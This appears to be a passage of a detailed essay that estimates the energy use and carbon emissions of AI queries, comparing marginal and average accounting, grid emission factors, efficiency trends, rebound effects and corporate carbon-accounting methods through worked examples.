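When the load rises from one request a second to four, output nearly triples but power rises by only 12%. Each extra token over that range takes about 0.19 joules, a sixth of the average at four requests a second. An extra 500-token answer therefore takes about 0.026 Wh, compared with an average of 0.16 Wh. Doubling the load from eight requests a second to 16 increases output by only 3%, so the server is nearly full by then and further requests would mostly have to wait.

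A query can also add more energy use than the average. While an agent worked on the same server, the GPUs drew about 150 watts between model calls and 800 during them. A request that reaches idle GPUs causes most of that increase. At the 48 tokens per second the server produces for a single user, the extra energy is roughly 14 joules per token, about 12 times the average at four requests a second.

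The energy a request adds depends on which request came first, so marginal energy is an awkward basis for dividing the total among requests. Suppose two requests would each take 1,000 joules alone but 1,200 together. Whichever joins second adds only 200 joules, and assigning 200 to each would leave 800 unassigned. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each request's marginal energy over every possible order of arrival, which here assigns 600 joules to each.

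*JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated Shapley values by running every possible subset of eight requests on small open models. Running all eight together took 1,989 joules above idle, compared with 8,532 joules one at a time. Dividing the energy by token count, a common shortcut, assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. In the worst case, a request with an 8,254-token prompt was assigned 2,528 joules by token count and 975 by Shapley value. The groups had at most 16 requests, far fewer than a large service may handle at once.

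*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) models a request's energy as a fixed amount plus an amount for each output token. According to *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026), a median of 52% of request energy is used just to keep the GPU ready, and the share reaches 79% when there are few users and short answers. A request doesn't add that energy if the GPU would have been on anyway.

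Few operators publish both kinds of figure, but Boettiger Lab, a university research group in Berkeley, does for the models it hosts. Its "all-in" carbon per token includes idle hours, while its "working" figure covers only the minutes when the model handles more than five tokens a second. The working figure is an average over those minutes, although the lab calls it marginal. It includes power the GPUs would have drawn even without the extra token.

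Training adds nothing to the short-run cost, even for a lightly used model whose average footprint is 96% training. Neither does making the chips.

### When demand lasts

The long-run marginal cost is the extra energy and emissions from a rise in demand that lasts long enough for the operator to buy chips and build data centres. Operators can't plan to fill every server, because they keep some capacity spare for bursts of requests.

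If an operator runs the server in the table at four requests a second and keeps the rest of its capacity for bursts, handling another four requests a second all day would require a second server. Each extra token would then take 1.15 joules, the same as the average and six times the short-run figure. Making the second server would also add emissions.

A single prompt will almost never cause an operator to order a server. But if one prompt in a million does, and the order provides capacity for a million prompts, the expected effect of each is still one prompt's worth of capacity. The average per query is therefore a reasonable estimate for regular use, though it is too high for queries sent at quiet hours, because the busiest hours determine how many servers the operator needs.

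But if demand grows to use every available chip, skipping one prompt makes room for someone else's, and electricity use stays the same. Fernandez and colleagues argue that the question would then be how to allocate computing rather than how to use less of it.

Revenue from users also helps pay for the next training run. If developers scaled training energy in proportion to use, one more query would cause about as much future training energy as the average query's share of training energy, or 0.033 Wh for the 45,000 MWh model with 2.5 billion queries a day. If they would train the same models regardless, it would cause none. The real effect probably lies between these and depends on how the user pays. A customer who pays by the token adds revenue with every query. A monthly subscriber pays the same for ten prompts as for a thousand, so cancelling the plan affects the developer's training budget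 more than skipping a prompt.

### The power station that responds

Grid carbon intensity is the average emission factor across all power stations. The marginal factor, as *CATS* (2026) defines it, is the extra carbon dioxide from one more unit of demand, and it depends only on the power stations that change their output in response. Nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms usually produce what they can regardless of demand, so the extra electricity often comes from gas or coal.

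Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, modelled this for PJM, the largest American grid operator, whose area includes northern Virginia's data centres. In January 2025 the average was 350 g/kWh, but an extra 100 megawatts of demand caused 650. For the electricity behind the median Gemini prompt, that gives

average: 0.24 Wh × 350 ÷ 1,000 = 0.084 g

marginal: 0.24 Wh × 650 ÷ 1,000 = 0.156 g

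Over that month, the extra 100 megawatts would cause about 48,000 tonnes of emissions, but location-based accounting would assign only 26,000 of them to the data centre. The other 22,000 would raise the grid average and so appear in other customers' emissions accounts.

The 650 g/kWh estimate is probably too high. Shi and Yan's model ignores transmission limits and has coal plants responding in 45% to 49% of hours, whereas PJM's own data show coal responding in 21% to 28% of five-minute intervals. But even the typical efficient gas plant in the study emits 380 g/kWh, more than the January average.

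The marginal factor also depends on the size of the change in demand. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, a coal plant emitting 960 g/kWh would have met the next unit of demand. That plant had only 47.5 megawatts to spare, so a 100-megawatt increase would also have drawn on a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh, for a combined rate of about 660 g/kWh. The coal plant's rate therefore applies to a single prompt but not to a whole data centre.

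On other grids, extra demand may add very little carbon. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives the example of California at midday, when solar can supply about 60% of the electricity. During a surplus, extra demand can use solar power that would otherwise go to waste.

Marginal emission factors are useful for choosing when and where to run computing, but not for dividing total emissions among customers. In a test-grid study that Shi and Yan cite, only shifting computing according to marginal factors reduced emissions, while shifting it according to average factors left them about the same or slightly higher. But applying the marginal rate to every customer assigned them, in total, more than twice the emissions the system produced.

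These factors assume that the power stations stay the same. A data centre that runs for 20 years can lead companies to build new plants or keep old ones open, and planners use a long-run marginal emission rate to include those changes. *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (2025) recommends a 2022 paper by Gagnon and Cole on planning with this rate. The long-run rate can be lower than the short-run rate if the new supply is wind and solar, or similar if the data centre burns its own gas at 640 g/kWh.

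### Sunk carbon

Economists call spending that nobody can recover a sunk cost, and advise ignoring it when choosing what to do next. Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024), in *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, apply the same principle to the emissions from making servers. They compare an old server with a newer, more efficient one in the same data centre, in grams per year for each point of benchmark performance:

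| | Old server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manufacturing | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Electricity | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Sum | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Total for the data centre if the job runs here | 1.39 | 1.12 |

The Green Software Foundation's carbon standard uses the sum, which favours the old server. But both servers already exist, so the data centre's total includes the emissions from manufacturing both wherever the job runs. Choosing the old one raises the total by 24%. In a case study of 740 servers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, following the standard raised emissions by up to nearly 30%.

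Both results depend on very clean electricity. The two-server example assumes a Swedish grid, and if its carbon intensity were 30% higher, the new server would have the lower sum and the mistake would disappear. But Bashir and colleagues counted only the manufacture of the processors, and counting whole servers would make the mistake possible on dirtier grids.

The paper covers hardware, but the argument also applies to models. Suppose a popular model has 0.02 grams of training emissions and 0.12 grams of electricity emissions per query, while a little-used model has 0.10 and 0.08. Because both models already exist, sending a query to the little-used one causes 0.04 grams less, even though its total is higher, at 0.18 grams against 0.14. Including training in the comparison would steer users away from the more efficient model, which would keep its training emissions per query high.

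One objection is that this reasoning applies to every query. Each user can say that training is over, so nobody's query carries any of its emissions, even though the developer trained the model to answer those queries. In their 2026 paper on dividing training emissions, Noman Bashir and colleagues treat past emissions as sunk when an operator decides where to run a job, but include them in reports. Otherwise, the training emissions would disappear from every account, as can happen with open models that many companies adapt.

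I find this division convincing, but the sunk carbon argument covers only past emissions, and the next model hasn't been trained yet. A user who cares about future training has a reason to look at a developer's past training emissions as a sign of what revenue from queries will pay for, though not to count them as emissions from the next query.

### Which figure to use

For the median Gemini prompt on PJM's January grid, the electricity emissions depend on the question:

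| Question | Energy | Grid factor | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this prompt's share of the total? | 0.24 Wh | 350 g/kWh | 0.084 g |
| What does one extra prompt cause today? | 0.04 Wh | 650 g/kWh | 0.026 g |
| What does a lasting habit cause, per prompt? | 0.24 Wh | 650 g/kWh | 0.156 g |

The 0.04 Wh is only an illustration, because it applies the ratio of one-sixth from the small server above to Google's much larger service.

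A user deciding whether to send one prompt needs the short-run figure. No outsider can calculate it well, because it depends on how busy the servers are and which power station responds to the extra demand. At a grid connection point in Ashburn, Virginia, the type of plant responding changed from one five-minute interval to the next more than half the time. The published average without training is a cautious substitute on most grids, unless the prompt would reach an idle machine. The long-run figure is the right one for a daily habit, such as running a coding agent. A user choosing between existing models should compare the energy each uses to answer and leave training out.

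A company's report needs attributional figures, including hardware and a share of training, because all companies' accounts should add up to the real total. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) defends national and regional average emission factors as standard practice for such figures, and notes that renewable energy certificates don't necessarily reduce marginal emissions. Shi and Yan recommend that a data centre also report the emissions its demand causes, which is good advice if the company keeps the two totals separate.

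Grid planners need to know total demand in megawatts and when it peaks. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, at OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh each, average about 35 megawatts, whereas a single data centre campus can change its load by hundreds of megawatts within an hour. On 22 July 2026, a transmission fault in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand onto backup supplies. Planners must also decide years ahead, and forecasts of annual growth in American demand differ by more than a factor of four, according to Fernandez and colleagues. To turn a per-query figure into a forecast, planners would need the number of queries at the busiest hour, the length of each, and the computing that companies plan to use for training.

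## How energy per query has changed

A planner who forecasts demand years ahead also has to guess how much energy a query will use by then. Google has published the only before-and-after figure for a large commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. It used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, which implies about 7.9 Wh a year earlier. That is 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for an answer from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so Google's service may have been unusually inefficient at the time.

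### Google's 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues split the fall into two factors:

33 ≈ 23 (model improvements) × 1.4 (better use of the machines)

The two factors multiply to 32, which accounts for almost all of the reduction. The researchers give no separate factor for new chips. They credit the whole reduction to software, but their list of likely causes also includes Google's own chips and efficient buildings.

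Emissions per prompt fell 44-fold. Emissions from electricity alone fell 47-fold, partly because Google's market-based carbon intensity dropped by a factor of 1.4. Using the location-based intensity, which barely changed, the fall would have been about 35-fold. Hardware emissions fell 36-fold because each prompt used the machines for less time, which suggests that most of the energy saving also came from shorter machine time rather than lower power draw.

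Google's median is the average energy of whichever model serves the middle prompt, so the 33-fold fall may reflect a model becoming more efficient, a smaller model taking its place in the middle, or both. Suppose, using invented figures, that model A used 7.9 Wh per prompt in 2024 and 2 Wh a year later, while a new model B used 0.24 Wh. If B then served the middle prompt, Google would report a 33-fold fall, with a factor of four from improving A and a factor of eight from moving users to B.

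Google hasn't published the figures needed to make this split for Gemini. Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that the median can change as Google adds models and users change their behaviour.

Moving people to a smaller model is a real saving if the answers are as good, and Google reports that their quality rose. But it doesn't reduce the energy used by people who stay on the large model, and total consumption may have fallen much less than the median. Newer models don't always use less energy, either. AI Energy Score found that nine of 15 comparable new models used at least as much energy as older ones.

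### What each improvement saves

Tests that change one thing at a time on open models give a rough idea of how much of the 23 could have come without changing the model.

The saving from batching depends on the starting batch size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), going from one request to 64 on a single H100 cut the GPU energy per output token 43- to 47-fold. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, in 1,858 configurations. Larger batches cut energy per token three- to fivefold, and the gain levelled off once the GPU was busy. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), going from 32 requests to 256 saved only about 25% for a 70-billion-parameter model. A large service in 2024 already ran sizeable batches, so Google's modest factor of 1.4 for machine use is plausible. Larger batches also make each user's text appear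 more slowly, which limits how large an operator can make them.

Chung and colleagues compared the newer B200 chip with the H100, holding both to the same maximum delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The largest saving was for a model with 235 billion parameters, which benefits from the B200's larger memory. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, *The 1/W Law* (2026) projects 2.8 times as many tokens per joule on the B200 as on the H100. Its power figures for the B200 are projections, so the measured median, equivalent to about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule, is the better guide.

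Lower precision means storing the model's numbers in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the chip moves less data per token but has to do extra work converting between formats. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models used more energy than 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons at batches of 8 to 16 requests, by a median of 30%, but less in 11 of 12 comparisons at batches of 65 to 256, by a median of 11%. *TokenPowerBench* reports a larger saving of about 30% for Llama 3 405B.

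Results for 4-bit models vary much more. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) collects figures from separate studies of models with around 65 billion parameters, and puts the energy per token at about 3.5 joules with 16 bits and 1.2 with 4. But *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared several software methods for lowering precision, and the two worst 4-bit methods used about four times as much energy as the full-precision model. Lowering precision to 4 bits therefore doesn't guarantee a saving.

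Mixture-of-experts models save energy because the chip fetches only some of the parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues compared two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of similar size, one that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token and one that uses all of its 32 billion. The first activates about a tenth as many parameters but used only 3.56 times less energy per token. Idle parameters still take up memory, and a 235-billion-parameter version that activates 22 billion used more energy than the 32-billion model because it had to run on more GPUs. The energy saving can therefore be much smaller than the 10- to 100-fold cut in computation and data transfer that Google claims for the design.

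In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Each pass fetches the large model's parameters once, so the accepted tokens share the energy of that fetch. Batching already shares the same fetch among users, so the two savings overlap.

In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured five drafting methods on 11 open models. With a single request, the best method for each model saved a median of 54% of decode energy. At a batch size of 64, the best methods saved between 15% and 52%, and some others used more energy than ordinary decoding. These runs used coding prompts. Every method had fewer tokens accepted on conversation than on code, so the savings for chat are probably smaller.

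Dutta, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested speculative decoding on single requests in *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies*. The newer methods mostly cut energy use by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, but every method they tried raised it when Llama 70B summarised news articles.

Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's output so that the small one can answer nearly as well. Google made its Flash models this way. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 32-billion-parameter model used 2.7 to 3.0 times as much energy per token as one with 8 billion. A smaller model can also run larger batches at the same speed.

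| Change | Energy per token falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| B200 instead of H100 | 1.5 |
| 8 bits instead of 16, large batches | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Speculative decoding, batch of 64 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Mixture of experts instead of a dense model of the same size | 3.6 |
| 8 billion parameters instead of 32 billion | 2.7 to 3.0 |

An operator can make the changes in the first three rows without replacing the model, and together they cut energy per query by a factor of about 2 to 5. Reaching Google's factor of 23 would take a further factor of 5 to 11, and the last two rows together provide about 10.

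This comparison is rough because Google mostly uses its own chips, savings measured separately don't multiply exactly, and Google may have made improvements that tests on open models don't capture. Still, it suggests that most of the factor of 23 came from serving the median prompt with a different model.

### Did chips improve 150-fold?

Chip energy efficiency has improved much more slowly than Google's median energy per query has fallen. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the arithmetic a leading chip can do per joule doubles about every two years. At that rate, a 33-fold gain from chips alone would take about ten years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three years per doubling for machine learning GPUs. Nvidia released the H100 and B200 18 months apart, and the measured gain between them was about 1.5-fold, close to the 1.7-fold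 gain that the two-year trend implies.

Zeke Hausfather cites the same trend in the article that Skeptical Science republished, but says Nvidia's chips have gained roughly 150-fold since 2016. Doubling every two years would give only about a 25-fold gain over that time, and a 150-fold gain would require doubling every 16 months.

Lower precision explains the difference. Epoch AI lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's chips at 16 bits, and dividing them by Nvidia's power ratings gives the operations per joule:

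| Chip and year | 16-bit operations per second | Rated power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 300 W | 0.07 × 10^12 |
| H100, 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| B300, 2025 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10^12 |

At 16 bits, the B300 does about 25 times as much arithmetic per joule as the P100, which matches Epoch AI's trend. The B300 can also work with 4-bit numbers, which the P100 could not, and it is about six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Multiplying 25 by 6 gives Hausfather's figure of 150.

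His other comparison, that the B300 uses about a quarter of the H100's energy per operation, has the same problem. It compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one. At 16 bits, the gain over those three years is only 1.3-fold.

The 150-fold gain applies to models that work as well with 4-bit numbers as with more precise ones, and it covers only arithmetic. A chip generating text spends most of its time and energy moving data to and from memory, so the gain alone does not mean that an answer takes 150 times less energy than on a 2016 chip.

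### More tokens and more users

Efficiency gains lower the energy per token, but the number of tokens per task has grown. Chung and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on the same chip with and without reasoning:

| | Chat | Problem solving with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| GPU energy per token | 0.15 J | 0.31 J |
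| GPU energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy. Long answers fill the chip's memory with keys and values, so fewer users can share the chip and batching saves less energy.

Coding agents can use enough energy per prompt to cancel even a 33-fold efficiency gain. Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh per coding prompt is about 19 times the 7.9 Wh that Google's figures imply for a median prompt in May 2024. Oviedo and colleagues also calculate that a service's total energy use more than doubles if one query in ten is a long reasoning query.

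The number of users and tasks has grown too. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* cites reports that China's models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, around a thousand times as many as in early 2024. If energy per token had fallen 33-fold every year, total energy use would have stayed roughly level over those two years.

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. That looks too high as a general rate. The strongest evidence for it is Google's 33-fold fall, much of which probably came from a change of model. Estimates for a ChatGPT query fell from 3 Wh in 2023 to 0.3 Wh in 2025, mainly because analysts corrected their assumptions about answer length.

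Total electricity consumption has kept rising. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, while global electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that AI-focused data centres will triple their use.

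Ordinary chat accounts for little of this growth. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Kauf (2026) argues in *Key questions on energy and AI* that the projected growth depends on newer uses such as agents. Reducing the energy used per chat answer further would therefore hardly change the forecast.

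### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, and the extra use cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Hausfather thinks this is happening with AI. He argues that if 150-fold gains in chip efficiency were going to reduce AI's energy use, they would have done so by now. That is a fair argument against expecting efficiency alone to reduce total energy use. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth in energy use, because models also became more useful and companies spent heavily to attract customers.

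From his own logs, he estimates that his eight weeks of coding, which used about 170 kWh, would have used 950 kWh on hardware from 2020. If he would have sent the same prompts anyway, the newer hardware saved 780 kWh. If the higher cost of using the older hardware would have made him send fewer than about a fifth as many, the newer hardware increased his consumption. Nobody has measured how AI users respond to such a change, so it is hard to settle whether more efficient hardware reduces total consumption.

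The price of electricity probably doesn't drive any rebound. On his median day, Couch used about 1.3 kWh and $17.50 worth of tokens. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost 13 cents, less than 1% of the price of the tokens. But the improvements that save energy also reduce the time each query occupies an expensive chip, which lowers the cost of serving it.

Efficiency can also increase use when power is scarce. Ma and colleagues note that the electricity a building can draw limits how many tokens it can serve, so an operator that uses less energy per token can sell more tokens. The building then uses as much electricity as before. Under these conditions, total consumption depends mostly on how fast companies can build and connect data centres. Kauf reports that the IEA has kept its outlook for 2030 close to last year's despite the surge in investment, because gas turbines, transformers,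 grid connections and memory chips are all in short supply.

Oviedo and colleagues are more optimistic, expecting recent improvements to cut energy use per query by a further factor of 8 to 20. They point out that efficiency gains restrained data centre electricity demand while the internet and cloud computing expanded. Part of that earlier gain came from moving work out of poorly used company server rooms into large, well-run data centres. Google, whose PUE is already 1.09, can't repeat it. In 2025, data centre electricity demand grew almost six times as fast as total electricity demand, so efficiency is no longer limiting it as much as it once did. Without the gains, though, the same work would have needed far more electricity.

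### What this does to training's share

As answering a query takes less energy, training makes up a larger part of the query's footprint, even if training energy doesn't change. In the worked example, training the model takes 45,000 MWh, which adds 0.033 Wh to each query. That is 0.4% of the total if answering takes 7.9 Wh, and 12% if it takes 0.24 Wh. An analyst could reasonably have ignored training in 2024 but would have to include it a year later.

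A short service life raises the share further, and more queries lower it. The table gives training's share for the same model before and after a tenfold fall in the energy of an answer:

| Use of the model | Answering takes 0.3 Wh | Answering takes 0.03 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion queries a day for 18 months | 10% | 52% |
| 2.5 billion a day for 6 months | 25% | 77% |
| 10 billion a day for 18 months | 3% | 21% |
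| 25 billion a day for 18 months | 1% | 10% |

Training's share stays at 10% if the number of queries grows tenfold while the energy per query falls tenfold. If use grows more slowly than efficiency, the share rises. The size of the rebound in use therefore affects how training energy is amortised as well as total demand.

How an efficiency gain changes training's share of total energy depends on its source. A better chip can reduce the energy of both training and answering, so it may leave the share about the same. Larger batches and speculative decoding mainly reduce the energy of answering, so they raise training's share. Distillation also raises it by lowering the energy per answer, and the share rises further if an analyst counts part of the energy used to train the larger model that the small one depends on.

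## Accounting methods and a complete worked estimate

Companies that buy AI services increasingly have to report the emissions those services cause, and most have only a bill to work from. In 2026 several groups published methods for estimating emissions from that bill. Two of these methods give estimates that differ about ninefold for the same short chat answer.

### Dollars or tokens

The crudest method multiplies spending by an average emission factor for a whole industry. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a framework from the carbon accounting company Watershed, applies it to FinCo, an invented firm that spends $100,000 a year on a large model for 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens. At 0.134 kg of emissions per dollar, the US factor for data processing and hosting, the estimate is 13.4 tonnes. Watershed's more detailed method, based on tokens, gives 5.4 tonnes.

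The industry average is a poor fit because AI companies charge much more per unit of electricity they use than ordinary web hosts. Llopis-Garcia found that spending-based figures were 1.7 to 12.3 times the token-based ones, depending on the model's price and the grid. Spending-based figures also can't be used to tell whether a customer cut its emissions by moving to a smaller model, except through the lower price.

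Bistline, in *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, reports an even wider spread. An illustrative company's emissions are 54 tonnes according to a common benchmark that runs one request at a time, but 3 to 4 tonnes according to Watershed's most detailed estimate. The lower estimate may well be closer to the truth, but its agreement with the token-based method is weak evidence of this, because both start from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt.

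### Watershed's defaults

For models on large cloud services, Watershed proposes this formula:

electricity in Wh = (input tokens × 0.32 + output tokens × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × PUE of 1.10

The user multiplies the result by the grid's carbon intensity, then adds 0.017 kg of hardware emissions and 0.1 kg of training emissions per million tokens. Watershed wants companies to report training emissions on a separate line because the estimate is so uncertain. If the provider is unknown, the method uses more than twice the energy per token, a PUE of 1.56 and training emissions of 0.5 kg per million tokens.

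The 0.32 and 0.96 are estimates rather than measurements. Watershed assumed that Google's median prompt has about 500 tokens and that an output token uses three times the energy of an input token. The two defaults reproduce Google's 0.24 Wh exactly if 375 of the 500 tokens are input and 125 are output. If the median prompt is longer than 500 tokens, both defaults are too high.

### Llopis-Garcia's factors

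Llopis-Garcia instead starts from laboratory measurements. He averages the energy that open models used on H100 chips in the ML.ENERGY benchmark within three size classes. Mid-size models average 0.43 joules of GPU energy per output token. He multiplies this by 1.5 for the rest of the server, 1.1 for idle machines and a PUE of 1.2, which gives 0.236 Wh per 1,000 "effective" tokens.

Effective tokens put different kinds of token on one scale:

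effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × fresh input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

The division by 1.339 avoids counting the same energy twice, because the benchmark's energy per output token already includes reading the benchmark's prompts.

His best-known number, 0.039 kg per million tokens, covers electricity, hardware, data centre construction and training for a mid-size model on the world-average grid (483 g/kWh). It is calculated with 85% of tokens as input and none cached. It is about a third too low for an answer with as many output tokens as input tokens, and about four times too high for a coding agent that re-reads a cached context. The full formula is a better choice for anyone with separate token counts.

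Anyone using the method has to guess the size of closed models, mostly from their price tier. Llopis-Garcia puts GPT-4o in the middle class, for example, but acknowledges that a published energy estimate would place it among the largest models. Moving a model from the middle class to the top one multiplies its estimated electricity use by 3.7. In his example of a 200-person firm, a year's use of ChatGPT and the OpenAI API causes 8.5 kg of emissions, or 26.1 kg if every model belongs one class higher.

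### EcoLogits, Greenpixie and the authors' interests

EcoLogits takes its energy per token from the same benchmark as Llopis-Garcia, so agreement between them would not independently confirm either estimate. EcoLogits omits input tokens, which hardly matters for a short answer but would cut the energy estimate for Llopis-Garcia's typical coding-agent request 12-fold. It also needs data from inside the customer's software, which an accountant working from a quarterly bill doesn't have.

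Greenpixie, a company that estimates emissions from cloud computing, ran open models on H100 and B200 chips and fitted a statistical model of how energy per token depends on model size, traffic and deployment. The company assigns closed models to size ranges and samples from each range to show the uncertainty. The approach is sensible, but Greenpixie doesn't publish its energy-per-token estimates, so outsiders can't check the results.

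Some of these methods come from firms that sell carbon accounting. Watershed's clients include Anthropic and, according to Trellis' *New suggested way to estimate AI emissions*, Walmart and Dollar Tree. Sustainable AI Group, the firm behind CLEER, has a similar commercial interest. Watershed argues that most published estimates of AI's footprint are too high. That conclusion favors its AI clients, but its own defaults are the highest of the methods compared here.

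### One chat answer, two methods

Take a chat answer with 500 input tokens, none of them cached, and 500 output tokens. Watershed's defaults give

(500 × 0.32 + 500 × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × 1.10 = 0.70 Wh

0.70 Wh × 341 g/kWh ÷ 1,000 = 0.24 g

The 341 g/kWh is the American average. For Llopis-Garcia's mid-size model, the same answer is

(500 + 0.30 × 500) ÷ 1.339 = 485 effective tokens

485 × 0.236 ÷ 1,000 = 0.11 Wh

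0.11 Wh × 341 g/kWh ÷ 1,000 = 0.039 g

| | Watershed | Llopis-Garcia, mid-size model | Llopis-Garcia, largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 0.70 Wh | 0.11 Wh | 0.43 Wh |
| Electricity emissions | 0.240 g | 0.039 g | 0.145 g |
| Hardware and buildings | 0.017 g | 0.002 g | 0.009 g |
| Training | 0.100 g | 0.003 g | 0.013 g |
| Total | 0.36 g | 0.044 g | 0.17 g |

Multiplying 1,000 tokens by the factor of 0.039 kg per million tokens gives 0.039 g, a ninth of Watershed's total. Using the full formula and the same grid for both methods narrows the gap to eightfold. Electricity accounts for 64% of the difference, training for 31% and hardware for 5%.

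**Electricity.** The gap is easiest to explain for the chat exchange that Llopis-Garcia uses as typical, with 928 input and 282 output tokens. Watershed's formula gives 0.62 Wh for it and his gives 0.099 Wh, a ratio of 6.3, which has three parts:

6.3 ≈ 1.1 (PUE) × 2.4 (prompt length) × 2.4 (laboratory or Google)

Google's 0.24 Wh already includes cooling and power losses, so applying a PUE of 1.10 to numbers derived from it counts that overhead twice. The next factor depends on whether Google's median prompt has 500 tokens, as Watershed assumes, or 1,210, as in this exchange. The last factor is the gap between Google's figure and the energy Llopis-Garcia calculates for the exchange.

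His figure is probably too low. For each model, he picks the most efficient test setting that produces at least 20 tokens a second for each user. Averaging all the settings that meet that speed would raise the mid-size energy 2.9-fold, to 0.33 Wh for the 500-token answer. He calls his central figure the low end of a range, and the published estimates that could describe a mid-size model are 2.4 to 7.2 times higher. For the largest models, some published estimates are higher than his and others are lower.

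Watershed divides 10,000 tonnes of training emissions by 100 trillion lifetime tokens. Llopis-Garcia divides 2,040 tonnes, Meta's figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, by 695 trillion. His estimate of training emissions per token is 34 times lower because his total is 4.9 times smaller and his token count is 7 times larger.

Watershed bases its figure of 10,000 tonnes on the Llama 3.3 model card, which it found listing 11,390 tonnes next to 7 million GPU-hours. The two numbers can't describe the same training run. At 700 watts per GPU, 7 million hours use about 4,900 MWh, so the grid would have had to emit over 2,000 g/kWh to produce 11,390 tonnes, about twice as much as a coal plant. Meta's figures for the three Llama 3.1 models (420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes) add up to 11,390, so it is probably their combined total. The mistake makes little difference for a very large model, since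 training the largest Llama 3.1 model alone emitted 8,930 tonnes.

The lifetime token count matters more. Llopis-Garcia's number comes from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, served over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. At that rate, a model would pass Watershed's 100 trillion in under eight weeks. That early rate may not last a year, and OpenAI didn't say whether it counted cached tokens. Still, 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 1,000 tokens each would come to about 900 trillion tokens a year, so several hundred trillion is plausible for a very popular model. In Watershed's example, training's share of FinCo's emissions is 83% if the model serves 10 trillion tokens and 5% if it serves a quadrillion.

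**Hardware.** Watershed assumes that an H100 produces 2.4 billion tokens a year, while Llopis-Garcia's mid-size figures imply about 30 billion. He counts a whole server, so his manufacturing emissions per GPU are three times Watershed's, but the higher output makes his emissions per token lower.

### A reasoning answer and an agent session

The same formulas work for longer tasks. Suppose a reasoning model reads 500 tokens and writes 5,500, of which the user sees 500. Suppose also that an agent makes 24 model calls, as in Couch's median coding session, and that each call is the size of Llopis-Garcia's typical coding request: 84,600 input tokens, 91% of them cached, and 400 output tokens. The agent's session has about two million tokens.

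| | Watershed | Llopis-Garcia, mid-size model | Llopis-Garcia, largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning answer | 6.0 Wh, 2.7 g | 1.0 Wh, 0.38 g | 3.7 Wh, 1.4 g |
| Agent session | 725 Wh, 486 g | 28 Wh, 16 g | 103 Wh, 63 g |

Watershed's estimate is still about seven times the mid-size estimate for the reasoning answer, but 30 times for the agent session. Watershed has no default for cached input, so its formula treats every re-read token as fresh. The framework recommends a separate, lower rate where the provider reports cached tokens. If a cached token uses 10% as much energy as a fresh one, the estimate for the session falls from 725 to about 140 Wh.

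Its emissions fall less, to about 290 g, because Watershed still assigns training and hardware emissions in full to every cached token. Training then accounts for 204 g, or 71% of the total. A model doesn't need more training when an agent reads the same file 24 times, so the training figure is due more to the choice to count by token than to what the agent does.

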